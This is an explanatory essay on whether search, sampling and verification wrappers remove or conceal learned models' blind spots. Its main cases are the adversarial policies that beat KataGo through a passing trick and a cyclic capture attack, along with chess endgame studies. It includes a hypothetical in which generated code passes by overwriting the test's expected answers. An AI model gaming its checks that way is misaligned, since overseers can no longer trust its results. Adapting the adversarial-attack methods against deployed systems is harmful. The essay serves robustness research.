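# Does wrapping learned models in search and verification fix or hide their blind spots?

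## What are blind spots, and what does it mean to wrap a model in search or verification?

A learned model is a program that gets its behavior from training on examples or from practice, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Modern Go engines, image classifiers and large language models are examples. Such a model can be very good on average and still have a blind spot, a particular kind of input on which it repeatedly fails. Engineers therefore often build a larger system around the model that looks several moves ahead, generates many answers and keeps one, runs tests, or checks a proof before accepting it. The question here is whether the larger system fixes these blind spots or only makes them harder to find, and the answer depends a good deal on how the system checks or chooses among the model's outputs.

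A *blind spot* is a class of inputs on which a learned model is reliably wrong although it does well on average. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) defines the term formally for image classifiers. Given a set of images D, a model f and a performance measure p, such as the share of true cases that the model finds, a blind spot is a coherent subset Ψ of D for which p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D \ Ψ), meaning that the model does far worse inside Ψ than outside it. "Coherent" means that a person can name what the images have in common, such as cars photographed in snow. A random handful of misclassified pictures does not count, because its members share nothing. As *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out, someone who has just trained a model does not know what its blind spots are, and the algorithms that look for them can return groups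 with no common theme.

The definition also applies, more loosely, to board positions and to questions for a language model. These cases often have no fixed set D, so the class may consist mostly of inputs that nobody has written down yet.

### Average case and worst case

A model's average-case performance is its success rate on inputs from ordinary use, and its worst-case performance is its success rate on inputs an opponent would choose. A blind spot can ruin worst-case performance while barely changing the average. If a model fails on every input in a class that makes up one in ten thousand ordinary inputs, those failures lower its average accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but someone who knows the class and sends nothing else will see the model fail every time. In the best-known example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023)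 describes a program trained to attack the superhuman engine KataGo. The program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but lost to human amateurs. Since amateurs can beat it, the program is not simply a better player than KataGo, and its wins point to a specific flaw in KataGo.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model answered every variant correctly on every repeat. The gap shows how much inconsistency a single-try average can hide, even when nobody is attacking the model. The test does not measure resistance to attack, because it does not search for further questions that a given model would fail.

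### Three wrappers

A *wrapper* is the search, verifier or tool check around a learned model. The model, called the *generator*, proposes moves, answers, code or proofs. The *verifier* is whatever accepts, rejects or scores a proposal.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays games by searching ahead through possible moves. Its neural network takes a position and returns a *policy* and a *value*. The policy is a probability for each move, which steers the search toward promising lines. The value is the expected result of the game from that position, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end. Training moves the value closer to the actual results of games the program plays against itself, and the policy closer to the move probabilities produced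 by the search.

The search itself, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats one cycle many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the cycle into selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. In selection, the program starts at the current position and walks down the tree of lines it has already examined. At each of its own turns it takes the move with the highest score. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, slightly simplified, the score is

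Q + α · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far below the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of positions already examined below the current one, n is the number of those below this move, and α sets how much the program explores. On the opponent's turns, the program assumes the reverse preference. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it (expansion) and runs the network on it to get a value (evaluation). It then updates the average for every move along the path with that value (backup). After hundreds or thousands of cycles, the program plays the move it has examined most. The number of positions it examines before moving is its number of *visits*.

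For example, let values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and set α to 1. Move A has a policy probability of 0.8, eight visits and an average value of 0.6. Move B has a probability of 0.2, one visit and a value of 0.5. Their scores are 0.87 and 0.80, so the search explores A again. Now suppose the network gives the new position it reaches a value of only 0.1. A's average falls to 0.54 and its score to just under 0.80, while B's score rises to 0.82, so the search explores B next. The search has begun to overturn the initial preference for A, but only because the network gave the new position a low value. If the network had given it 0.6, the search would have continued with A.

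Sampling is simpler. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one can ask N times and keep one answer. Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the median of a list. The model writes twenty drafts, a script tests each on a few lists whose medians the programmer knows, and the programmer gets the first draft that passes. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the N drafts is correct. If each draft is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 88% for p = 10% and N = 20. If p is zero, coverage is zero however many drafts the model writes.

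Coverage only helps if something picks out the right draft. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish two ways of picking in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Ranking compares the candidates and takes the top one, as in *best-of-N*, where the system submits the highest-scoring answer even if all N are bad. Verification checks each candidate separately against a standard and can reject them all. Both methods can select a wrong draft. For example, one draft of the median function might sort the list and return the middle element, which is right only for lists of odd length. If the programmer's test lists all have odd length, that draft passes. This kind of error, where the verifier accepts a wrong proposal, is called a *false acceptance*.

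The strictest outside tool is the proof assistant, a program in which people or models write mathematics so that a computer can check every step. A model might write a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the finished proof and accepts it only if each inference follows the rules. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university teaching text, describes this principle as untrusted search over a tiny trusted base. The model may reach its proof by guesswork, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. The text also warns that this design is not automatically sound, because the rules in the trusted part may contain a mistake.

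Every verifier also works from a *specification*, the formal statement, test suite or instruction that defines what counts as correct. The official manual of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, describes a tool that catches some bugs and some dishonest presentations by replaying stored proofs through the kernel. According to the manual, the result is meaningful only to a reader who trusts the formal statement of the theorem.

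### Where the verdict comes from

For blind spots, the main difference among these wrappers is whether the same learned model or something outside it checks the results. Game rules, executed tests and proof kernels are outside checks. A search that relies on the network's own evaluation uses the same model to check, as does a language model that rereads its own answer.

Many real systems mix the two. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the exact rules of the game, which score any line of play that reaches the end. The network scores the lines that stop short, which from an opening position is nearly all of them. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, uses even less outside information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes its search as running inside a learned model of the game, where a network predicts even the positions that follow from a move.

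Silver and colleagues offer a reason why search could improve on the network it uses. AlphaZero averages all the evaluations in a branch, and errors tend to cancel in an average. Classical chess search takes the best move for each side in turn (minimax), which can carry the largest error to the root of the search. The argument holds when some evaluations are too high and others too low. But a blind spot is an error shared by a whole class of positions, so if a branch lies mostly within that class, its average is about as wrong as the individual evaluations.

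Language models that check themselves also tend to miss mistakes in their own replies that they can correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", in either the user's message or the model's own reply. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the rate of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own reply. The models had the knowledge to correct these planted errors, and appending the word "Wait" after the mistake was an easy fix that closed most of the gap. The errors that models make by themselves look harder to fix. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of the rest may be due to gaps in knowledge, which no change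 of presentation would fix.

An outside verdict has faults of its own, as the odd-length test lists show, but it is useful because those faults need not coincide with the generator's. A second language model acting as judge falls between an outside verdict and the generator's own, because it is a separate model but may have been trained on much the same material.

### Two intuitions

The case for wrapping a model starts from the observation that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Wei gives the example of sudoku in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*: a puzzle takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Computer scientists suspect that this gap is real for a very large family of problems, but that is still an open question, known as P versus NP.

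Something similar holds for plain facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open language models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested whether each model could produce the answers and whether it could recognize them. The models learned to recognize the answers before they could produce them, and recognition also held up better after further training on unrelated material. This is encouraging for using a model as its own verifier. But when the researchers changed the facts, the models switched to producing the new answers while still accepting both the old and new ones as correct. A verifier made from such a model would therefore accept outdated answers even after the generator had been corrected.

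The case against wrapping a model in verification starts from the fact that more sampling makes a false acceptance more likely, even if the verifier's error rate stays the same. Suppose the generator is always wrong on some question, and the verifier wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand. With a single sample, the chance of a false acceptance is 0.1%. With up to a thousand independent samples, stopping at the first answer that passes, it is 63%. Even where the generator is sometimes right, Stroebl and colleagues find a *precision ceiling*, a limit on the share of accepted answers that are correct, which further sampling cannot raise. An attacker who can see the verifier's responses doesn't have to rely on chance to find a wrong answer that passes.

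I would not call these intuitions rivals.

Both are true at once, and they differ only where the verifier makes mistakes. A longer search can't exploit a sudoku checker, because the checker makes none. Unit tests and learned judges do make mistakes, so the outcome depends on how often they err, on which inputs, and on how strongly the search or the attacker optimizes against them.

### Four fates of a blind spot

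Wrapping a model can remove a blind spot, make it rarer, move it or conceal it. The median function can illustrate all four outcomes. Suppose the unwrapped model nearly always writes the version that fails on lists of even length.

The blind spot is *removed* if an adaptive attacker can no longer find it with any realistic amount of effort. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs or retrains the attack against the defended system instead of replaying one that worked on the bare model. A wrapper that runs every draft on thousands of random lists and compares the results with a trusted library comes close to this standard. The standard is limited to realistic effort because nobody can try every input.

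A blind spot is *rarer* if it still exists but people encounter it less often, or an attacker needs more effort to reach it. Suppose the wrapper tests a draft on only three random lists, each as likely to be even in length as odd. All three are odd one time in eight, and then the faulty draft passes. A user who asks once is much better off than before. But the wrapper gives little protection against someone who wants the faulty version and can keep resubmitting it, since they need only about eight tries on average.

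A blind spot has *moved* when the old failure is gone but another part of the system now fails. Suppose the tests now cover even lengths thoroughly, but the script lets the model's code write to the file that holds the expected answers. A draft that overwrites those answers with its own output passes even if that output is wrong. The weakness is now in the file permissions, so adding more test lists would not fix it.

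Finally, the blind spot is *concealed* if the fault remains but the usual measurements stop showing it. This can happen whether or not the fault becomes less frequent. If all the test lists have odd length and the same lists serve as the benchmark, the wrapped system scores 100%, but users with even-length lists get wrong medians as often as before. Stroebl and colleagues filtered programs with the short test suites of HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of coding tasks, and then graded the programs that passed with much longer suites, which exposed errors in some of them. They note that these errors would have gone undetected if the short suites had also been used for grading.

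## When does looking ahead correct a wrong judgement?

A search can correct a network's wrong judgement of a position in two ways. It can follow the game to its end, where the rules give the actual result, or it can reach later positions that the network evaluates more accurately. Both require the search to explore the right line of play, and the network largely determines which lines it explores.

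### Searching to the end, and stopping short

Searching every line to the end of the game gives the exact value of a position. Each final position is a win, a draw or a loss under the rules. One move earlier, the player to move picks the continuation that ends best for them, which gives that position its true value. Repeating this step backwards gives the true value of every earlier position. The calculation doesn't use the network, so the network's errors can't affect the result. The program can prove a win without searching every line, because it needs only one winning move at each of its own turns, whatever the opponent replies. If there is a forced mate in three, a search that has covered those three moves will therefore correct any misjudgement by the network.

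Computers have calculated the outcome of every chess endgame position with up to seven pieces and stored the results in tables called tablebases. They cannot do this for the full game, so a chess program stops its search early and uses an evaluation function, either a network or a handwritten formula, to estimate the value of the positions where it stopped. Errors in those estimates can affect which move it plays.

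The best-known result of stopping a search early is the *horizon effect*. The computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, describes it as delaying moves that push an inevitable loss beyond the program's maximum depth. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) traces it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. Any human player can see that Black's pawns will capture a white bishop on a4, but the program looks only three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player). If White first offers a pawn that Black has to take, the offer and the capture use up two of the three half-moves, and the search ends with the bishop still on the board. The program therefore counts the loss of a pawn instead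 of a bishop, so it gives the pawn away and then loses the bishop too.

Searching two half-moves deeper exposes the trick here, unless White has a second pawn to offer. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar benefit from longer search in the 2004 world championship match. Vladimir Kramnik had prepared a line that his engine evaluated as winning, but his opponent, Peter Leko, let an engine calculate for longer, and it found a mating attack that beat the line.

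### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Around 1980 several researchers found that searching deeper can also make decisions worse. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, reported an infinite class of game trees on which deeper search makes the decision more and more random. According to Nau (1983), this happens with a wide class of evaluation functions. Nau and others studied several games, including one from Judea Pearl in which each position at the bottom of the tree is a win or a loss independently of the others. The effect disappears if the search reaches the end of the game.

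Looking further ahead can make a program choose worse moves, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each player always has two moves, and a player who is winning always has exactly one move that keeps the win. An evaluation function misjudges one position in ten, at random. In a won position, a program that looks one half-move ahead, and chooses at random when both moves look equal, picks the right move 90% of the time. That falls to 86% if it looks two half-moves ahead, 83% with three and 77% with four. This happens because the program scores each position by the continuation that looks best for the player to move. A lost position therefore looks won if the function overrates either of the two positions that follow it, which happens 19% of the time.

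Whether looking ahead corrects a wrong judgement depends on how much neighbouring positions differ. If every position within two half-moves had the same true result, looking two half-moves ahead would cut the chance of misjudging the starting position from 10% to between 2% and 4%. Later work by Nau and others, summarized in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), identified three conditions for strong pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions: many moves per turn, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with only a few distinct values. Nau and others found pathology to be uncommon in real games, though it occurred in certain sub-games of chess.

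Similarity between neighbouring positions helps look-ahead correct a wrong judgement only if the model's errors are random. Inside a blind spot the errors are systematic, so neither similarity nor averaging helps much.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also tested Monte Carlo tree search, which averages values instead of taking the best one at each turn. They built artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*, the chance that a move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one. At a rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions in every setting tested, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 visits. At 0.9 the effect was clearest with many moves per turn and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. They also proved that at a rate of 1, more search can worsen decisions even with a perfect evaluation function, if the program explores so evenly that it ignores the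 values it has found. Good and bad moves lead to about the same share of won positions deep in the tree, so their average values become nearly equal. The proof needs an extreme exploration constant, over 8,500 for a search of 1,000 visits, but the experiments showed the effect at much lower constants.

The researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to judge positions, and estimated that 40% to 50% of those they sampled have a critical rate above 0.9. I wouldn't conclude from this that chess programs get worse with more search, because the critical rate varies during a game and the tree search in these experiments had no learned policy to guide it.

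### How long a wrong first impression lasts

With a learned policy, the search spends its visits much more selectively, and this creates a different problem. AlphaZero-style programs pick the move with the highest selection score, written here with c in place of the earlier α:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

As before, Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the policy (its *prior*), N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is the strength of exploration. c grows slowly during the search in Zahavy and colleagues' version, but a constant is close enough for an example.

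Suppose a program is considering a move that loses to one surprising reply. Values run from −1 to 1 and are given from the opponent's side, and c is 1.5. The opponent's obvious reply has an average value of 0.10 and a prior of almost 1. The refutation has a prior of 0.001, and the program gives it a starting value of 0.05 until it has tried it. The search first tries the refutation when

0.05 + 1.5 · 0.001 · √N > 0.10 + 1.5 · √N / (1 + N)

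The left side grows with √N. The last term on the right shrinks because nearly all the visits have gone to the obvious reply. The two sides cross at about 2,750 visits. With a prior of 0.0001 they cross at about 130,000, so a prior ten times smaller delays the first look almost fiftyfold. These counts are for that one position. If it gets only a tenth of the search's visits, the program needs about ten times as many in total.

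If the value network correctly rates the refutation as winning, at 0.9, the search keeps returning to it. But after 2,750 visits at about 0.10, it still takes another 2,750 visits at 0.9 to raise the position's average to 0.5.

But the network may also misjudge the new position. If it returns 0.05 again, and keeps returning 0.05 for the positions that follow, the search makes its second visit to the refutation after about 7,900 visits and its tenth after about 130,000. If it returns −0.2, the first visit makes the refutation look even worse, and the search doesn't make its second until after about 164,000 visits.

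The search needs far more visits if the line contains a second surprising move with the same numbers. It would need about 2,750 visits below the first refutation before it tried the second one. If the values stay at 0.10 and 0.05, that takes roughly 8.4 billion visits to the original position. Zahavy and colleagues could run at most 100 million per position, because a larger search tree would not fit in memory.

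This is why a guarantee about unlimited search is of little use when search time is limited. √N grows without limit, so any move with a prior above zero eventually gets tried. For a related selection rule without priors, Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that the search finds the best move in the limit. But Coquelin and Munos showed a year later that in the worst case the time needed can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree, as Nguyen and Ramanujan recount.

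### Where search repairs errors in chess

Small endgames give the clearest test because tablebases supply the right answer. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) checked Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on every non-trivial position with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In endings with a queen against a rook, the network alone made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions. With a search of 400 visits per move, it made 46. Mistakes fell from 20,884 to 423 in endings where each side had one pawn, and from 252 to zero where each had one rook. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, found that 400 visits sharply reduced the endgame mistakes of both engines.

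The remaining errors fit the mechanism above. In the queen-against-rook endings, search corrected all the policy's mistakes where the result was only a few moves away, and the mistakes it left were in longer wins and draws. In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, the policy ranked the wrong queen move higher, but the value network rated the right one much higher, so the search switched after a few visits. In another, the policy was right and the value network was wrong. Searches of up to 1,600 visits replaced a winning pawn move with a king move that only draws, and the program chose the winning move again with 2,700 visits or more. In a third position, both the policy and the value network were wrong, and the search needed about 12,000 visits to correct them.

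For ordinary positions nobody has a table of right answers, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions instead. One of their checks lets Leela play its own recommended move and compares its evaluations before and after. If the move really is the best one, the two should agree almost exactly. On 400,000 positions from master games, large gaps became much rarer with more search:

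| Visits | Gap above 0.1 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

Most of the correction happens in the first hundred visits. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 visits, reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Some of the failures mattered for play. In one master game, Leela recommended a rook move and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate dropped to zero because the move allowed a mating attack.

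These rates come from positions that were not chosen to expose errors. Fluri and colleagues also searched for errors on boards without pawns, where rotating the board should not change the evaluation. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the positions with the largest differences in evaluation between the original and its rotated copy. Against Leela with 1,600 visits, it found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as random sampling. Even this search understates the errors, because an engine passes the check if it misjudges a position and its rotated copy in the same way.

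Results for Go endgames are less consistent. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo, the Go engine mentioned earlier for its losses to a trained attacker, with a program that solves certain endgames exactly. On 22 hard problems, 100 visits raised the strong network's success rate from 58% to 74%. With larger budgets, up to 102,400 visits, the rate rose further and then fell. On one problem, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It rated the winning and losing moves almost equally throughout. A weaker network improved steadily on the same problems. With so few problems, the strong network's decline may be partly due to chance, and Husna and Müller suspect that luck decided several of the correct choices.

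### Puzzles made to mislead engines

Composed puzzles are harder for a search because composers hide the solution behind moves that look bad. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested Leela and Stockfish on Plaskett's puzzle, in which White, already behind, gives up a knight and forces mate in 15 moves. In a corrected version, Leela missed the mate after examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a different first move and 7.4%, about 4.4 million, followed the right one. When the researchers played the right first move, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions. Stockfish, which searches more broadly, found it from the starting position in 24 minutes. More search, or a different spread of search across moves, could correct the error in this case.

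Fortresses are a different kind of difficulty. In a fortress, the weaker side holds a draw because the stronger side has no way in. In a famous example proposed by the mathematician Roger Penrose, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns, but the pawns lock in the queen and rooks, and the bishops all move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares. A person can see the draw from the structure, but a search finds only a long series of moves that change nothing.

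Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions of this kind and had AlphaZero evaluate each one. With a million search visits per position, a briefly trained version got 3.6% right. In one position, the network alone predicted a win for White, and the search correctly lowered the estimate to a draw. In Penrose's position, the network also predicted a win, but the search changed this to a loss, which is also wrong.

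The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, and its score rose to 96%. The improvement did not extend far beyond positions similar to those it had practised. It solved 15 of 17 held-back positions that were variations on ones it had practised, but only 2 of 17 when the researchers held back Penrose's position and all its variations.

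More search helped AlphaZero more on one set of puzzles than on another. In a separate comparison, with longer training, Zahavy and colleagues report its results at 1 million and 100 million visits. Its score rose from 32% to 66% on 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had found hard for engines, although the 32% figure has an error of almost ten points. On the fortress and Penrose set, its score rose only from 41% to 45%. Stockfish 15 gained more on that set, rising from 42% to 57% when it had twenty minutes per move instead of two.

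In their main experiment, the researchers tested a variety of players instead of deeper search. They trained ten AlphaZero players within one network, rewarding nine of them for reaching positions the others did not. Each player searched separately, and a rule then used the search statistics to choose one player's answer. At 100 million visits, the team solved 78% of the 200 hard puzzles, against 66% for ordinary AlphaZero. In a smaller experiment on other puzzles, a varied team also beat repeated searches by its single best player, so the gain did not come just from having more attempts.

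The selection rule did not always pick the right answer when one of the players had found it. At least one player had the right answer on 84% of the hard puzzles, six percentage points more than the selection rule achieved. On the fortress and Penrose set, the selected answers were right 50% of the time, and none of the ten players had the right value for 45% of the positions.

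## Did more search protect superhuman Go programs?

Wang and colleagues tested search against an opponent trying to win, which the endgame and puzzle experiments had not done. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. More search by KataGo lowered the attacker's win rate, but KataGo still lost 72% of its games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Later defences mostly stopped the attacks they were built against, but newly trained attackers beat those defences too.

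### Training against a frozen opponent

In these experiments the attacker places stones or passes like any other player, and it cannot tamper with the board or KataGo's code. Unlike an ordinary opponent, it can run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, though it cannot read the network's weights. Anyone who downloads the program has at least this much access. KataGo stays frozen, so it does not learn from its losses.

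KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained another program, the *adversary*, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained it only on positions where the adversary was to move, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A normal tree search assumes that the opponent picks moves the way the program itself would, but the adversary's search takes the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network. If KataGo tends to ignore a certain threat, the adversary's search will contain many lines in which KataGo ignores it.

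The adversary's network began with random weights and would have lost every early game against a full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started it against old versions from KataGo's published training history. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on to a later version. After the last version, they began to increase KataGo's search. The adversary's network was small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo.

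The adversary lost to amateurs, and when the researchers put it on a public Go server for a month, novice play was enough to defeat it. It therefore did not beat KataGo by being a better Go player. Longer training doesn't explain its wins either, because the best version used 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### The passing trick

The first successful adversary trained for about 20 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a single V100 graphics chip running for a day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Even without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

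The trick depends on how a game of Go ends. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Either may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring rules common in computer Go, every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area scores for a player only if no enemy stones border it. The adversary secured one small corner and scattered a few weak stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo had plenty of time to capture those stones, but it passed instead. The adversary then passed too, and KataGo's large area scored nothing because it contained enemy stones.

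KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play. Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting, so some observers suggested that KataGo had only behaved as a sensible person would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that it had trained under these scoring rules more than under any others.

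Search should catch this mistake easily, because the refutation of a bad pass is only two half-moves ahead, when the game is over and the rules give the exact score. With just 8 visits per move, KataGo cut the adversary's win rate to 15%. But the win rate rose to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's full 8-visit search instead of using only its network, so a very small search did not protect KataGo against an opponent that planned for it.

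The researchers then fixed this weakness with a hand-written rule. It forbids KataGo to pass until its only legal moves lie inside its own territory, in areas the opponent could not take with any sequence of moves. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

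But the rule created a new weakness by overriding the network's decision to pass. Go has standoffs, called *seki*, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it played into the standoff and lost its stones, and its opponent won by 25.5 points. Wang and colleagues found this weakness when another adversary learned to set up such standoffs repeatedly. That adversary beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

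### The cyclic attack

Training a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo produced a quite different attack, which worked even when KataGo searched heavily. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines of the grid form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring, and the adversary then encloses the ring from outside. Each side can now capture the other by filling its liberties first. KataGo could usually win this race by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no way to gain more. But it plays elsewhere while the adversary fills the ring's liberties one by one. The ring is so large that its capture decides the game.

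| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | original | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching about 2,400 times as many positions raised its win rate against the adversary from 2.7% to 28%. The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so the drop in the adversary's win rate from 82% to 72% is a difference of five games and could be chance, but the overall decline is too large for that. At an hour per move, KataGo would need more than five days of computing to play a 250-move game. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its matches against professionals.

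The adversary itself used only 600 search visits per move. More search did not help it and may have hurt slightly, which fits an attack that relies on patterns in KataGo's play rather than on looking many moves ahead.

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) attacked a replica of AlphaZero with a similar method in *Approximate Exploitability*. According to Wang and colleagues, this attacker won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move, enough to make it at least as strong as a top-200 professional. Search lowered the attacker's win rate more steeply here than in the attack on KataGo, but this may be due to a difference between the attackers rather than better use of search by the replica. Wang and colleagues also saw a steeper decline in their own experiments when they used a weaker adversary.

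People had been using KataGo since 2019, including many professionals who studied their games with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. The adversary that beat the latest network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier, weaker one, so further training had made KataGo stronger without making it safer against this adversary.

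### Why the search reacts too late

In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. On average, its predictions stayed unusually poor until about 40 or 50 moves from the end.

A race with made-up numbers shows why the collapse comes too late to help. Suppose KataGo's ring is down to five liberties, the small group inside also has five, and it is KataGo's turn. If KataGo starts filling liberties now, it wins the race by one move. If it plays elsewhere once more, it loses by one move. But to find the ring's capture, a search from this position has to look ten half-moves ahead, along a line in which the adversary spends five turns filling the liberties of a group that the network evaluates as safe. The policy network presumably gives those moves low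 probabilities because they would be wasted against a safe group. As in the earlier arithmetic on surprising moves, a second unlikely move in the same line can multiply the number of visits needed by thousands. A few moves later the capture is so close that almost any search finds it, but by then KataGo has lost the race.

Until it reaches the capture, the search also has to rely on the value network, which misjudges every position along the way for the same reason. The adversary avoids this problem because its search takes KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network, which keeps playing elsewhere on the board.

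The reason the network misreads rings is less certain. The LessWrong essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* recounts a theory from KataGo's developer, David Wu, that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works on groups shaped like a tree, with branches but no loops, and fails when the stones form a cycle. For example, each stone might add its own liberties to a running count and pass the count to its neighbours. This would count every liberty once on a branching group, but on a ring the count could travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, making the group look safer than it is. This example is only an illustration, since nobody has found such a procedure in the network. The essay questions whether the theory fully explains the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu answered that those problems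 contain no large cycle, and that KataGo fails specifically where there is one.

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a related rule of thumb that fails on loops. An *eye* is an empty point inside a group, and a group with two real eyes can never be captured. An eye is usually false, meaning it will eventually have to be filled in, if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. But when the group forms a loop, the stones around the eye connect through the rest of the loop, so an eye that looks false can be real. Wu says beginners make this mistake too but usually understand the exception after one explanation, whereas a network that has seen very few such groups in training applies the ordinary rule to them.

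Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap in it. The activity looked alike up to the 25th layer, but a few channels differed sharply at the 26th. A later KataGo network, trained on cyclic positions as a defence, differed from the old one in a similar pattern at those channels. These results suggest where the network handles rings, but they don't show what it computes there.

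### Other programs, and a person

The adversary was trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted replies as if the opponent were KataGo. Without retraining, it still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even these low rates suggest a shared weakness, since an adversary that loses to amateurs should not win any games at this level. The results probably understate how far the weakness is shared, because the search predicted replies that the other programs did not make.

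A person was better at transferring the attack to other bots. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without computer help during play. On the same public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat any opponent nearly every time. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

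In the attack that the LessWrong essay describes, the player starts taking away the liberties of KataGo's stones once they encircle a living group, even if an accurate count shows that the race is lost. KataGo tends to answer with small, slack moves elsewhere, like those AlphaGo used to play when it was far ahead. This method works against programs whose networks the player has never run, so an attacker can find a weakness in a public program and use it against a private one.

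### Adding the attack to KataGo's training

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its practice games began from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023 the blind spot appeared to be gone when the newest network was tested against the original adversary alone, which won none of 50 games even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move.

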